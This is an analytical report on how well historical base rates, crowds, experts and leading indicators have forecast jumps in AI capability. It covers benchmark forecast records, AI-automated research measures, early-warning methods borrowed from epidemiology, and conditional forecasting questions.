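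The researchers called a jump large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if it clearly departed from the earlier trend. Ten events met both conditions, affecting 12 of the 38 trends. They included the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first intercontinental missile. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any year.

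Several of these jumps came from thresholds. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes how aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed did not affect the transatlantic record until 1919, when they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The crossing speed then rose to about four times that of the fastest liner. Grace argues that people could have predicted the similar jump from long-range missiles by watching rockets improve, because any rocket with enough range to cross an ocean had to travel much faster than a plane.

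Single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, also had 4.6 jumps per trend of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for other measures. This is consistent with a narrow AI ability jumping more often than a general index.

Of the 20 trends with at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, 14 also had a sharp change in their rate of progress at the time of a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could conduct electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that forecasters should raise their estimate of future progress after a jump instead of expecting the old rate to resume.

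These rates are hard to apply to AI. The researchers chose trends they thought might contain jumps, so the figures are a loose upper limit for technology in general. They also used their own judgement to decide which jumps were robust. Only two of the trends concerned AI, the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. For image recognition, the researchers had only two years of earlier data to compare with the 2012 system AlexNet.

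The AI Impacts study's ten-year minimum is a bigger problem. At 15 ECI points a year, a ten-year jump would be 150 points, nearly 20 times the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The study would not count Mythos Preview's seven-month lead in cybersecurity, although that lead was enough for Anthropic to restrict access to the model. The study's base rate therefore covers events far larger than those that already concern governments and AI companies.

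The rate also applies to one trend at a time. If a government tracks 100 AI abilities, and each has a 0.1% chance of a very large jump in a given year, the chance of at least one such jump is about 10%. Related abilities may jump together, which would lower that figure. The chance of at least one smaller jump must be higher, but the historical data don't show by how much.

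## How well have crowds and experts forecast AI progress?

Other technologies are only a rough guide to how often AI capabilities will jump, so governments and companies also ask people what they expect. Since 2021, several organisations have collected numerical forecasts of AI progress, and the target dates for many of these have now passed. Most are forecasts of benchmark scores nine months to a few years ahead.

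### Forecasts of the MATH benchmark

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Hypermind, a website that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities. In August and September 2021, its forecasters predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. One benchmark was MATH, which Steinhardt's research group built from mathematics competition problems. The crowd expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it rose to 50.3% (Steinhardt, *AI forecasting one year in*, 2022).

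The crowd also expected 57% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, but the result was 68%. Both results were far into the tail of the crowd's distribution, so its intervals were wrong as well as its medians. The crowd did better on the other two benchmarks. Progress was somewhat faster than expected on a video test and somewhat slower on a test of whether altered images fool AI systems.

Part of the error on MATH was bad luck. The model Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the date the forecasts were for. If it had appeared a day later, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the same crowd didn't expect a score above 50% until 2025, so it was about three years too slow either way.

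Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Steinhardt had paid the forecasting group Samotsvety for a separate forecast, which they made with a tool that didn't have this limit. Minerva's score in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

Forecasters did better once they had seen Minerva. In July 2022, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd each predicted the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. But Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median was at one point 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%.

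A crowd's final forecast can be accurate without showing much foresight. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus users to forecast the best score by 2025. Their last forecast was 95%, and the result was 94.8%. But the question stayed open until the day it resolved, so the last forecast mostly reflects what people already knew.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

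In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI or other global risks, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts on 38 questions with what happened.

Superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 9.3% chance of reaching the score it later achieved on the MATH benchmark, and experts gave it 21.4%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of AI achieving a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. The average probability across these two outcomes and those on two language benchmarks was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts.

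Four surprises out of four is a much worse record than a single surprise, which would mean little. However, the same general improvement in language models contributed to all four, so they are not separate failures.

The superforecasters' first answers, from around July 2022, were even lower. Their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, a score Minerva had almost reached by the time they answered. They raised their forecasts in the second round, around October. The experts did better from the start, perhaps only because more of them had heard about Minerva.

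Across all 38 questions, on subjects from climate technology to nuclear weapons, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, but it did not beat simple trend extrapolation. The questions suited extrapolation because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined 69 questions that had come due by June 2023 and found no overall bias towards predicting too much or too little progress. The Metaculus crowd underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI research papers.

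Prieto also found that when forecasts were too high, they were often far too high. The result fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th percentile and the median. If forecasts are well calibrated, results should fall between those two points four times as often as below the 10th percentile.

### A good year for the crowd

In the AI Digest's 2025 survey, 421 people forecast AI progress about a year ahead. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the survey's organisers, describes the respondents as fairly junior, with unusually high expectations of AI. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. On each question, between 35% and 40% of those who answered also gave an 80% interval.

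| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
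| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome. The true share may be slightly lower, because Epoch raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after it first published its analysis. The intervals were about the right width for 2025, but five outcomes from a single year can't show how often such intervals would fail when the pace of progress changes.

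The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, when the previous record was 2%. The respondents' median was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards.

On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. The few dozen respondents who explained their answers often stressed how hard the tasks were instead of extending the existing trend. Many also expected AI companies to withhold high scores, because such scores would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks.

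The largest miss was on revenue, and old data caused part of it. The starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated starting figure therefore explains about $6 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew faster than even this optimistic group expected.

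Respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast for an increase was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for helping to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Together these forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the respondents' accuracy, but their least accurate forecast was for weapons, the most dangerous of the three abilities. Many had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people without specialist training.

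### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a fixed group of people about AI since June 2025. The panel, known as LEAP, includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its 339 experts include leading AI scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the survey reported in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

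| Question | When asked | Median expert | Other groups | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | 2025 | 75% | Public: 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | November to December 2025 | 14% | Not stated | At least 33% soon after the survey |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | April to May 2026 | 3.4 hours | Superforecasters: 3.5 hours; public: 3 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
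| AI solves or greatly helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | August to September 2025 | 60% chance | Not stated | AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scored forecasts by the panel and other groups. He found that AI passed the median expert's 2030 forecast for FrontierMath more than four years early. Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel but still predicted only 32% for the end of 2026.

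Some of Todd's other figures differ from the Institute's. Todd says AI reached 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33% for GPT-5.2. A commenter on that page notes that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 53% would mean eight. Either figure is more than double the median expert forecast for 2026, and even 33% matches the median forecast for the end of 2030.

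Todd also writes that most people expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached it in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* shows a narrower miss. On 8 May, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was above the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 but below the experts' and superforecasters' medians. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts still look too low, because the year had almost eight months left.

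Early scoring makes forecasters look more pessimistic about AI progress than they are. If AI scores 94% in 2026, a forecast of 75% for 2030 is already too low, but a forecast of 99% can't be shown to be too high until the end of 2030. The questions that can be scored now are therefore disproportionately those on which AI improved faster than expected.

The medians also hide much disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. On FrontierMath, 23% of the experts had a median forecast of at least 90% for 2030. On average, the experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030, similar to what some heads of AI companies predict, and a 28% chance to progress levelling off near its 2025 level. These averages are linear pools, so a policymaker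 who read them would have seen a substantial chance of much faster progress.

### Forecasts of a solution to a famous problem

The median expert correctly favored a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, giving it a 60% chance, but that forecast covered more than 15 years. This is about 6% a year if the chance was the same every year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came a little over a year after the survey. Experts disagreed widely here too, with a quarter giving more than 81% by 2040 and a quarter less than 30%.

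AI researchers in general expected a much longer wait. Todd reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. If the chance is the same each year, that implies only about a 4% probability of it happening by November 2026.

One result can't show that a 4% or 6% forecast was unreasonable, but forecasters also underestimated AI progress on FrontierMath and the Olympiad. Todd, who had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027, says the mistake was to expect a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

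### One forecaster, two measures

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, published new forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. Her forecasts for 2025 had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and far too low on revenue. For the end of 2026, her median forecasts were 24 hours for the 50% time horizon and 169 for the best ECI score.

These two forecasts are not very consistent. The time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the ECI record was 154. Epoch's rule of thumb is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so a 15-point gain implies three doublings, to about 39 hours. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours implies only 2.3 doublings.

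The difference comes from the trends she used. For the ECI, she continued the recent pace of 15.5 points a year. For the time horizon, she started from the slower average since 2019, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised that estimate somewhat in case progress had sped up. In June, the best ECI score was 162.5, slightly ahead of a straight line to 169.

Her time-horizon forecast looked too low within weeks, after METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she now expected more than 100 hours on tasks like METR's by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Her original forecast may never be clearly scored, because by May METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

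### Some forecasts were too fast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than humans within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had helped write the scenario, compared it with what had happened by the end of 2025. Progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, an event predicted for a year after publication would happen after about 18 months. By July 2026, new data had raised their estimate to about 75%.

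The result depends on how the predictions are combined. In the February analysis, counting each prediction separately instead of grouping them by subject would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The scenario also underestimated OpenAI's annualised revenue, which it projected would reach $18 billion by the end of 2025 but which reached about $20 billion.

Neither *AI 2027* nor Cotra's forecasts are aggregates. *AI 2027* also describes the course of events that Lifland and Kokotajlo considered most likely, and Todd notes that their most likely dates were earlier than their medians. Still, the scenario shows that not everyone underestimated AI. A government would have prepared too early if it had relied on the scenario, and too late if it had relied on LEAP's median for FrontierMath.

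### What the misses have in common

Several of the misses came from relying on an older trend. Todd admits often choosing a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last.

The LEAP panel's forecasts of the time horizon fit the same explanation. When the Institute opened that survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year would take 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or one doubling every seven months. That is the rate METR first estimated for 2019 to early 2025. If the 80% horizon instead doubled every 131 days, as METR found the 50% horizon had since 2023, it would reach about 5.8 hours. Todd forecast 6 hours.

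The panel would therefore have done better by extending the trend of the previous two years, even without foreseeing a new speed-up. Some panellists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on money or computing power. But when the survey opened, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the public evidence pointed towards progress at least as fast as before.

Todd says a second mistake is to read benchmark scores in percentage points. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster can account for this by extending the trend in log-odds, which is the log(p / (1 − p)) term in METR's formula, using the score as p.

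On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% in November 2024 to 40.7% in December 2025. Extending that trend to September 2026 gives 67% if the score keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or 89% if its log-odds keep rising at a constant rate. The second figure is much closer to the actual score of 94%.

Changing the scale is not enough, however. If the forecaster starts from o3's 24% in December 2024 instead of 2%, the log-odds forecast for September 2026 falls to 55%. The right starting point depends on whether o3's gain was a one-off jump or part of a trend that would continue. With one year of data, a forecaster could reasonably have believed either.

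Overly narrow intervals are a separate fault from inaccurate medians and need a different correction. Hypermind's forecasters made both errors on MATH in 2021. The AI Digest respondents had good medians and good coverage on most benchmarks, but both were poor on revenue. Todd checked five of his own LEAP forecasts. The outcome fell within his interval on three, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. Nobody has yet published how often outcomes fell within the whole LEAP panel's intervals, so the evidence against LEAP so far concerns its medians.

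Extending a recent trend can work well when the pace holds. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* measured how accurately AI models forecast world events. The best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, and scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending that trend in a straight line had the models matching superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. De Neufville reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the Institute announced in July 2026 that the models had probably matched superforecasters. The Institute meant that the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

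### Did any crowd see a change coming?

To anticipate a change in a trend, a crowd must forecast a departure from the trend, in the right direction, before the change happens. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tested this on its forecasting site, Foretell. Its researchers projected 16 quantities statistically and compared each projection with the crowd's forecast. They measured the difference as a share of the width of the projection's 95% interval.

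For US–China trade in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd predicted $510 billion, which was 0.8 interval widths below the projection. The actual figure was $560 billion, or 0.5 widths below it, so the crowd's error was 0.3 widths and the projection's was 0.5. The crowd correctly expected trade to be lower than projected but overestimated the difference.

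Over all 16 quantities, the crowd's average error was 0.34 and the projection's was 0.56. This is the best evidence here that a crowd can improve on a trend line. But the crowd was clearly better on only eight quantities, about equal on five, and worse on three. It expected US military spending on AI to rise above the trend, but spending fell below it. It also expected funding for facial-recognition companies to stay on trend, but funding dropped sharply.

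None of the 16 quantities measured what AI can do. Some questions stayed open after the period they covered had begun, so forecasters may have seen part of the answer. CSET checked the cases where this risk seemed greatest and found that it made no material difference. The results come from ordinary economic and political changes, whose causes people can follow in the news, whereas news about an unreleased AI model may not be public.

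The nearest equivalent for AI capabilities is Hypermind's 2021 forecast, in which the crowd expected MATH scores to rise from 6.9% to more than 50% in four years. This surprised Steinhardt, who had thought the problems would stay hard for longer. The crowd correctly expected progress to accelerate, but only gradually. Instead, a single model achieved most of the gain within a year.

In the other cases where forecasts clearly moved, they moved after the advance. Superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts after Minerva, and the AI Digest respondents raised theirs for FrontierMath after o3. Surveys of AI researchers show a similar shift over a longer period. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that their median date for human-level AI moved from 2061, in a survey published in 2018, to 2047, in a survey from 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release.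 The paper leaves open whether researchers had learned from recent progress or were repeating an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away.

Most of these exercises asked each question only once or began too late to capture opinion before the 2024 speed-up, so their results don't rule out that some crowd changed its forecasts early. LEAP is better suited to detecting such a change because it can ask the same people the same question again, but it first did so in April and May 2026, about six months after the acceleration at Anthropic began. Over the previous nine months, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 had risen by 0.20 levels on a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society, and the superforecasters' had risen by 0.39.

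## What could give a forecast aggregate earlier notice of a change?

Forecasters have usually raised their predictions of AI progress only after a new model set a record. To react sooner, they would need information that isn't yet in the scores, or a better way to interpret existing forecasts. Researchers have tested several ideas of both kinds, mostly for forecasting epidemics.

### Leading indicators in epidemics

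A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to change before the series people want to forecast. For example, someone with COVID-19 might search the web for "loss of smell" several days before a positive test enters the official count. In earlier work, using tweets about flu cut the error of one-week-ahead flu forecasts by about 30%, according to *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025).

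McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, tested five indicators on COVID-19 cases. Three came from medical insurance claims, one from a survey asking people whether they knew anyone ill nearby, and one from Google searches about losing smell or taste. The researchers forecast cases 7 to 21 days ahead in 306 US hospital regions from June to December 2020. Their basic model used only past cases:

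future cases = α + β₀ × (cases now) + β₁ × (cases a week ago) + β₂ × (cases two weeks ago)

They then added the same three values of one indicator and checked whether the forecasts improved. This is a demanding test because an indicator that rises and falls with cases won't improve the forecasts if past cases already contain the same information.

Most of the indicators improved the case forecasts on average, while replacing them with random noise gave essentially no improvement. But McDonald and colleagues call the gains modest. Even the best models scored only about 20% better than a forecast of no change, and about 10% better at the longest horizons, and part of that advantage came from the basic model.

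The indicators helped most when cases were flat or falling. When cases were growing by at least 25% a week, some of the models with insurance data did worse than the basic model. Only the Google searches helped on average during these upswings, and they had an unfair advantage in the test. Google released its figures at least a week late throughout 2020, but McDonald and colleagues used them as if they had been available immediately. For the other indicators, they used only the data available on each forecast date. Using the later, corrected data would have made the results look up to 10% better.

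Reich and colleagues also concluded that such indicators often fail during rapid increases. They mention data on which variants are circulating as a more promising source of information. Karlen-pypm, the model that predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave and then overshot its peak, used such data.

Variant data can reveal a turn before total cases do. Suppose a new variant causes 10 of every 100 cases and grows by 50% a week, while the older variants shrink by 10% a week. Weekly total cases go from 100 to 96, 95, 99 and then 110. A trend line drawn through the first two weeks of decline would predict a further fall, but anyone who tracks the two groups separately can calculate the upturn from the start. Web searches and insurance claims mostly reflect infections that have already happened, whereas a variant's growth causes future infections.

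### Candidate indicators for AI

AI companies have recently begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this share as one of three measures to help the public follow AI development. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured it. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into categories. Its model Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

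By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, though no task was fully autonomous. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while people only supervise.

Two values are a weak basis for predicting the next one. If the February figure was 1%, another rise of the same number of percentage points would give 51% in February 2027, while another rise of the same size in log-odds would give 92%. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it by the end of that year.

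The measure also gave no notice of the last change. METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025, and the measure was below 1% four months later, in February. This fits METR's view that other factors helped start the acceleration. The measure could still be useful for anticipating the next change if AI now drives most of the pace.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that in October the company's agents finished, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. In a September post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI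 said overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its usage figures, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

Engineers at Anthropic began producing more code before the acceleration there. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows that code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company published these figures only after the acceleration. Google DeepMind's experience suggests that such an indicator would also raise false alarms, since AI writes most of that company's production code but its progress has not sped up significantly.

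Staff surveys are even harder to interpret. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and wording, and partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. Anthropic later suggested that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers this very unlikely if it means that AI is worth as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work every hour.

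Tracking computing power would not have given earlier notice of the change at Anthropic either. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

Compute may be better at predicting a slowdown. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the fast growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on compute. Suppose a company spends 1% of its compute on reinforcement learning and increases that amount tenfold each year, while its total compute triples. The share would reach about 37% after three years and exceed 100% before the end of the fourth, which is impossible. Once the share reaches 100%, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total compute. Forecasters can use this reasoning to estimate roughly when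 growth will slow, before it shows in the scores. The prediction could still come true in 2027, but Anthropic's progress had not slowed by the autumn of 2026.

None of these figures has passed the test that McDonald and colleagues applied, which was whether an indicator improves forecasts based on a series' own past values. Each of their regressions used 6,426 observations, whereas Anthropic has published figures for only two dates on the share of research that Claude leads. Companies would need to publish the same measure regularly and keep the original values when they revise it before anyone could run a similar test.

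A company can also set an indicator's threshold too high to give much notice. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause. The company must act if it observes or expects such progress. In early November it said it might "imminently" meet this condition, while Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had. Anthropic had a separate early warning threshold for automated research, which METR thinks the company's models of 15 July may have crossed (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

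### Rising variance before a tipping point

Some researchers hope to detect an approaching change from the fluctuations in a series, without knowing what is causing the change. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues made this idea widely known in 2009. The system behind the series is like a marble in a bowl, which soon rolls back to the bottom if nudged. If the bowl slowly becomes flatter, the marble takes longer to return after each nudge, which scientists call "critical slowing down", and it wanders further from the centre. Eventually the bowl is flat and a small push sends the marble away for good.

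A simple equation describes the effect:

next deviation = φ × current deviation + random shock

The number φ is the share of a deviation that remains after one period. It is also the autocorrelation, meaning the correlation between each value and the one before. If the shocks have variance σ², the deviations have variance σ² / (1 − φ²). As φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance increases from 1.3σ² to 5.3σ². An analyst who sees both autocorrelation and variance rising may therefore suspect a tipping point is near.

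In an epidemic, the tipping point is a reproduction number (R) of 1. Below it, each case that arrives from abroad starts a chain of infections that dies out after 1 / (1 − R) cases on average. That is two cases if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9, so local outbreaks become larger and last longer before the disease begins to spread widely.

Early warning signals failed to anticipate Europe's second COVID-19 wave in 2020. Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, calculated ten indicators for 27 countries around the start of the wave. In theory, nine of the ten should rise. Of the 270 results, only 22 were significant increases, and 61 were significant decreases. No country had more than three rising indicators.

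Simulations by Dablander and colleagues show how early warning signals can be hidden before a second epidemic wave. The theory behind these signals requires a system that has settled down and then drifts slowly towards its tipping point. When they held the reproduction number at 0.5 for 200 days after a first wave, variance and autocorrelation rose before the second wave, as expected. When they held it there for only 50 days, the first wave was still fading, and its decline hid the signal. In most of Europe, the reproduction number had started to rise again before cases levelled off.

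The method does better when change is slow. *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems* found the expected signals in simulations of a measles-like disease in which vaccine uptake fell from 92% to 70% over 15 years. In *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence*, however, a detector tuned to balance missed outbreaks against false alarms still raised relatively many false alarms before a mumps outbreak in 2004, and its developers worried that users would stop paying attention.

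AI capability meets few of the conditions. It has no stable level to return to, so an analyst would have to study deviations from a trend line, and the choice of line would affect the result. The series is also far too short. Suppose the autocorrelation rises from 0.5 in the first half of the data to 0.8 in the second. An autocorrelation φ estimated from n results has a standard error of roughly √((1 − φ²)/n), so the analyst would need about 50 results in each half to be reasonably sure of the difference. METR's January 2026 series had 11 record-setting models, and at four new records a year, collecting 100 would take 25 years.

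Variance could also rise because of measurement error. METR's measurements became less precise as models approached the limit of what its tasks could measure, which would make the estimated time horizon fluctuate more even if progress were steady.

A change caused by a new training method is more like a kick to the marble than a flattening of the bowl, so there would be no slowing down to detect. The theory fits better if AI improves the research that produces better AI. Suppose each gain in research speed leads to a further gain r times as large. The total effect is then 1 / (1 − r) times the original gain, which grows without limit as r approaches 1. In principle, the effects of random advances would also last longer as r approached 1. A company with frequent internal measurements might be able to look for this, but the public data are too sparse.

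### How the COVID-19 scenarios fared

Forecasters can state what would happen under several assumptions about a cause of change, instead of predicting the cause itself. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, founded in December 2020, asked four to nine teams at a time to do this. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two assumptions about one uncertainty, such as high or low vaccine uptake, with two about another, such as a more or less contagious variant. The teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths 3 to 12 months ahead. The Hub combined their results in a linear pool and later began leaving out the most extreme values.

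*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) first compared the Hub's assumptions with what happened. The outcome fell between the high and low assumptions for 14 of the 19 uncertainties that could be checked against data. However, variants that the scenarios had not included disrupted half of the 14 published rounds, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. The Hub cancelled another round because Omicron appeared before the projections were released.

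A wrong projection may come from a bad model or from a scenario that never happened. To separate the two, Howerton and colleagues scored only the scenarios closest to reality, and excluded the weeks after an unexpected variant became dominant. That left 31% of the projected weeks. For cases, the aggregate's error was 46% lower than that of a forecast of no change. Its 95% intervals contained 79% of outcomes, compared with 40% for a typical individual model. These results overstate how useful the projections would have been to a government, because the scenarios were chosen afterwards and a government would not have known which one to believe.

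The projections were still poor at predicting upturns. The pooled median predicted only 24% of the increases that occurred. For Delta, the Hub assumed roughly the right level of contagiousness and warned that cases would probably surge again, but it missed the wave's timing and size. It did much better on the first Omicron wave, when the teams already had data from South Africa. Scenarios seem to give useful notice when a cause has appeared somewhere but its effects have not yet arrived.

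### A conditional question about automated research

A survey organiser could apply the same approach to AI by asking, "If AI automates much of AI research by a certain date, what will happen to the trend?" The question needs a checkable condition, such as outside evaluators confirming by 30 June 2027 that AI leads at least half of the research work at Anthropic. The outcome could be the gain in the best ECI score over the following 12 months.

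Each forecaster would answer three questions: how likely the condition is, what the gain will be if it holds, and what the gain will be if it doesn't. Suppose the crowd gives the condition a 40% chance. It expects a 70% chance of a gain above 25 points if the condition holds, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of such a gain is:

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 5% = 31%

If news then raises the chance of the condition to 80%, the chance of a large gain rises to 57% without another survey. Forecasters have already said how much the news should change their minds, so the aggregate can give notice before scores rise and before each forecaster reconsiders.

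Once the date passes, the organiser scores the probability of the condition with the Brier score. A year later, the organiser uses the weighted interval score to score the forecast for whichever case occurred, and discards the other forecast. One question would provide little evidence of skill, so the organiser would need to ask about several companies and dates. Adding a second uncertainty, as the Scenario Modeling Hub did, would also help. An agreement to slow development is an obvious choice, because Anthropic expects its figures to change if companies coordinate on the pace.

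The answers would not show how much automation itself speeds up progress. Faster progress also makes automation more likely, so the gain would probably be higher in the first case even if automation had no effect. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants notice of a change, but a government deciding whether to restrict automated research would need other evidence.

Analysts already reason this way informally. Cotra argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the Redwood Research post, the writer says they would radically shorten their expected timelines if they came to believe in a true fourfold speed-up. With agreed definitions and dates, an organiser could turn both claims into forecasting questions that can be scored. METR has also run a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

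### Reading more than the median

Disagreement among forecasters could be a warning sign, but the single example here can't show that it predicts error. In one Scenario Modeling Hub round, after the first Omicron wave, the models' projections differed widely and were poor. Howerton and colleagues note that a shortage of information while cases were low may explain both the disagreement and the poor projections.

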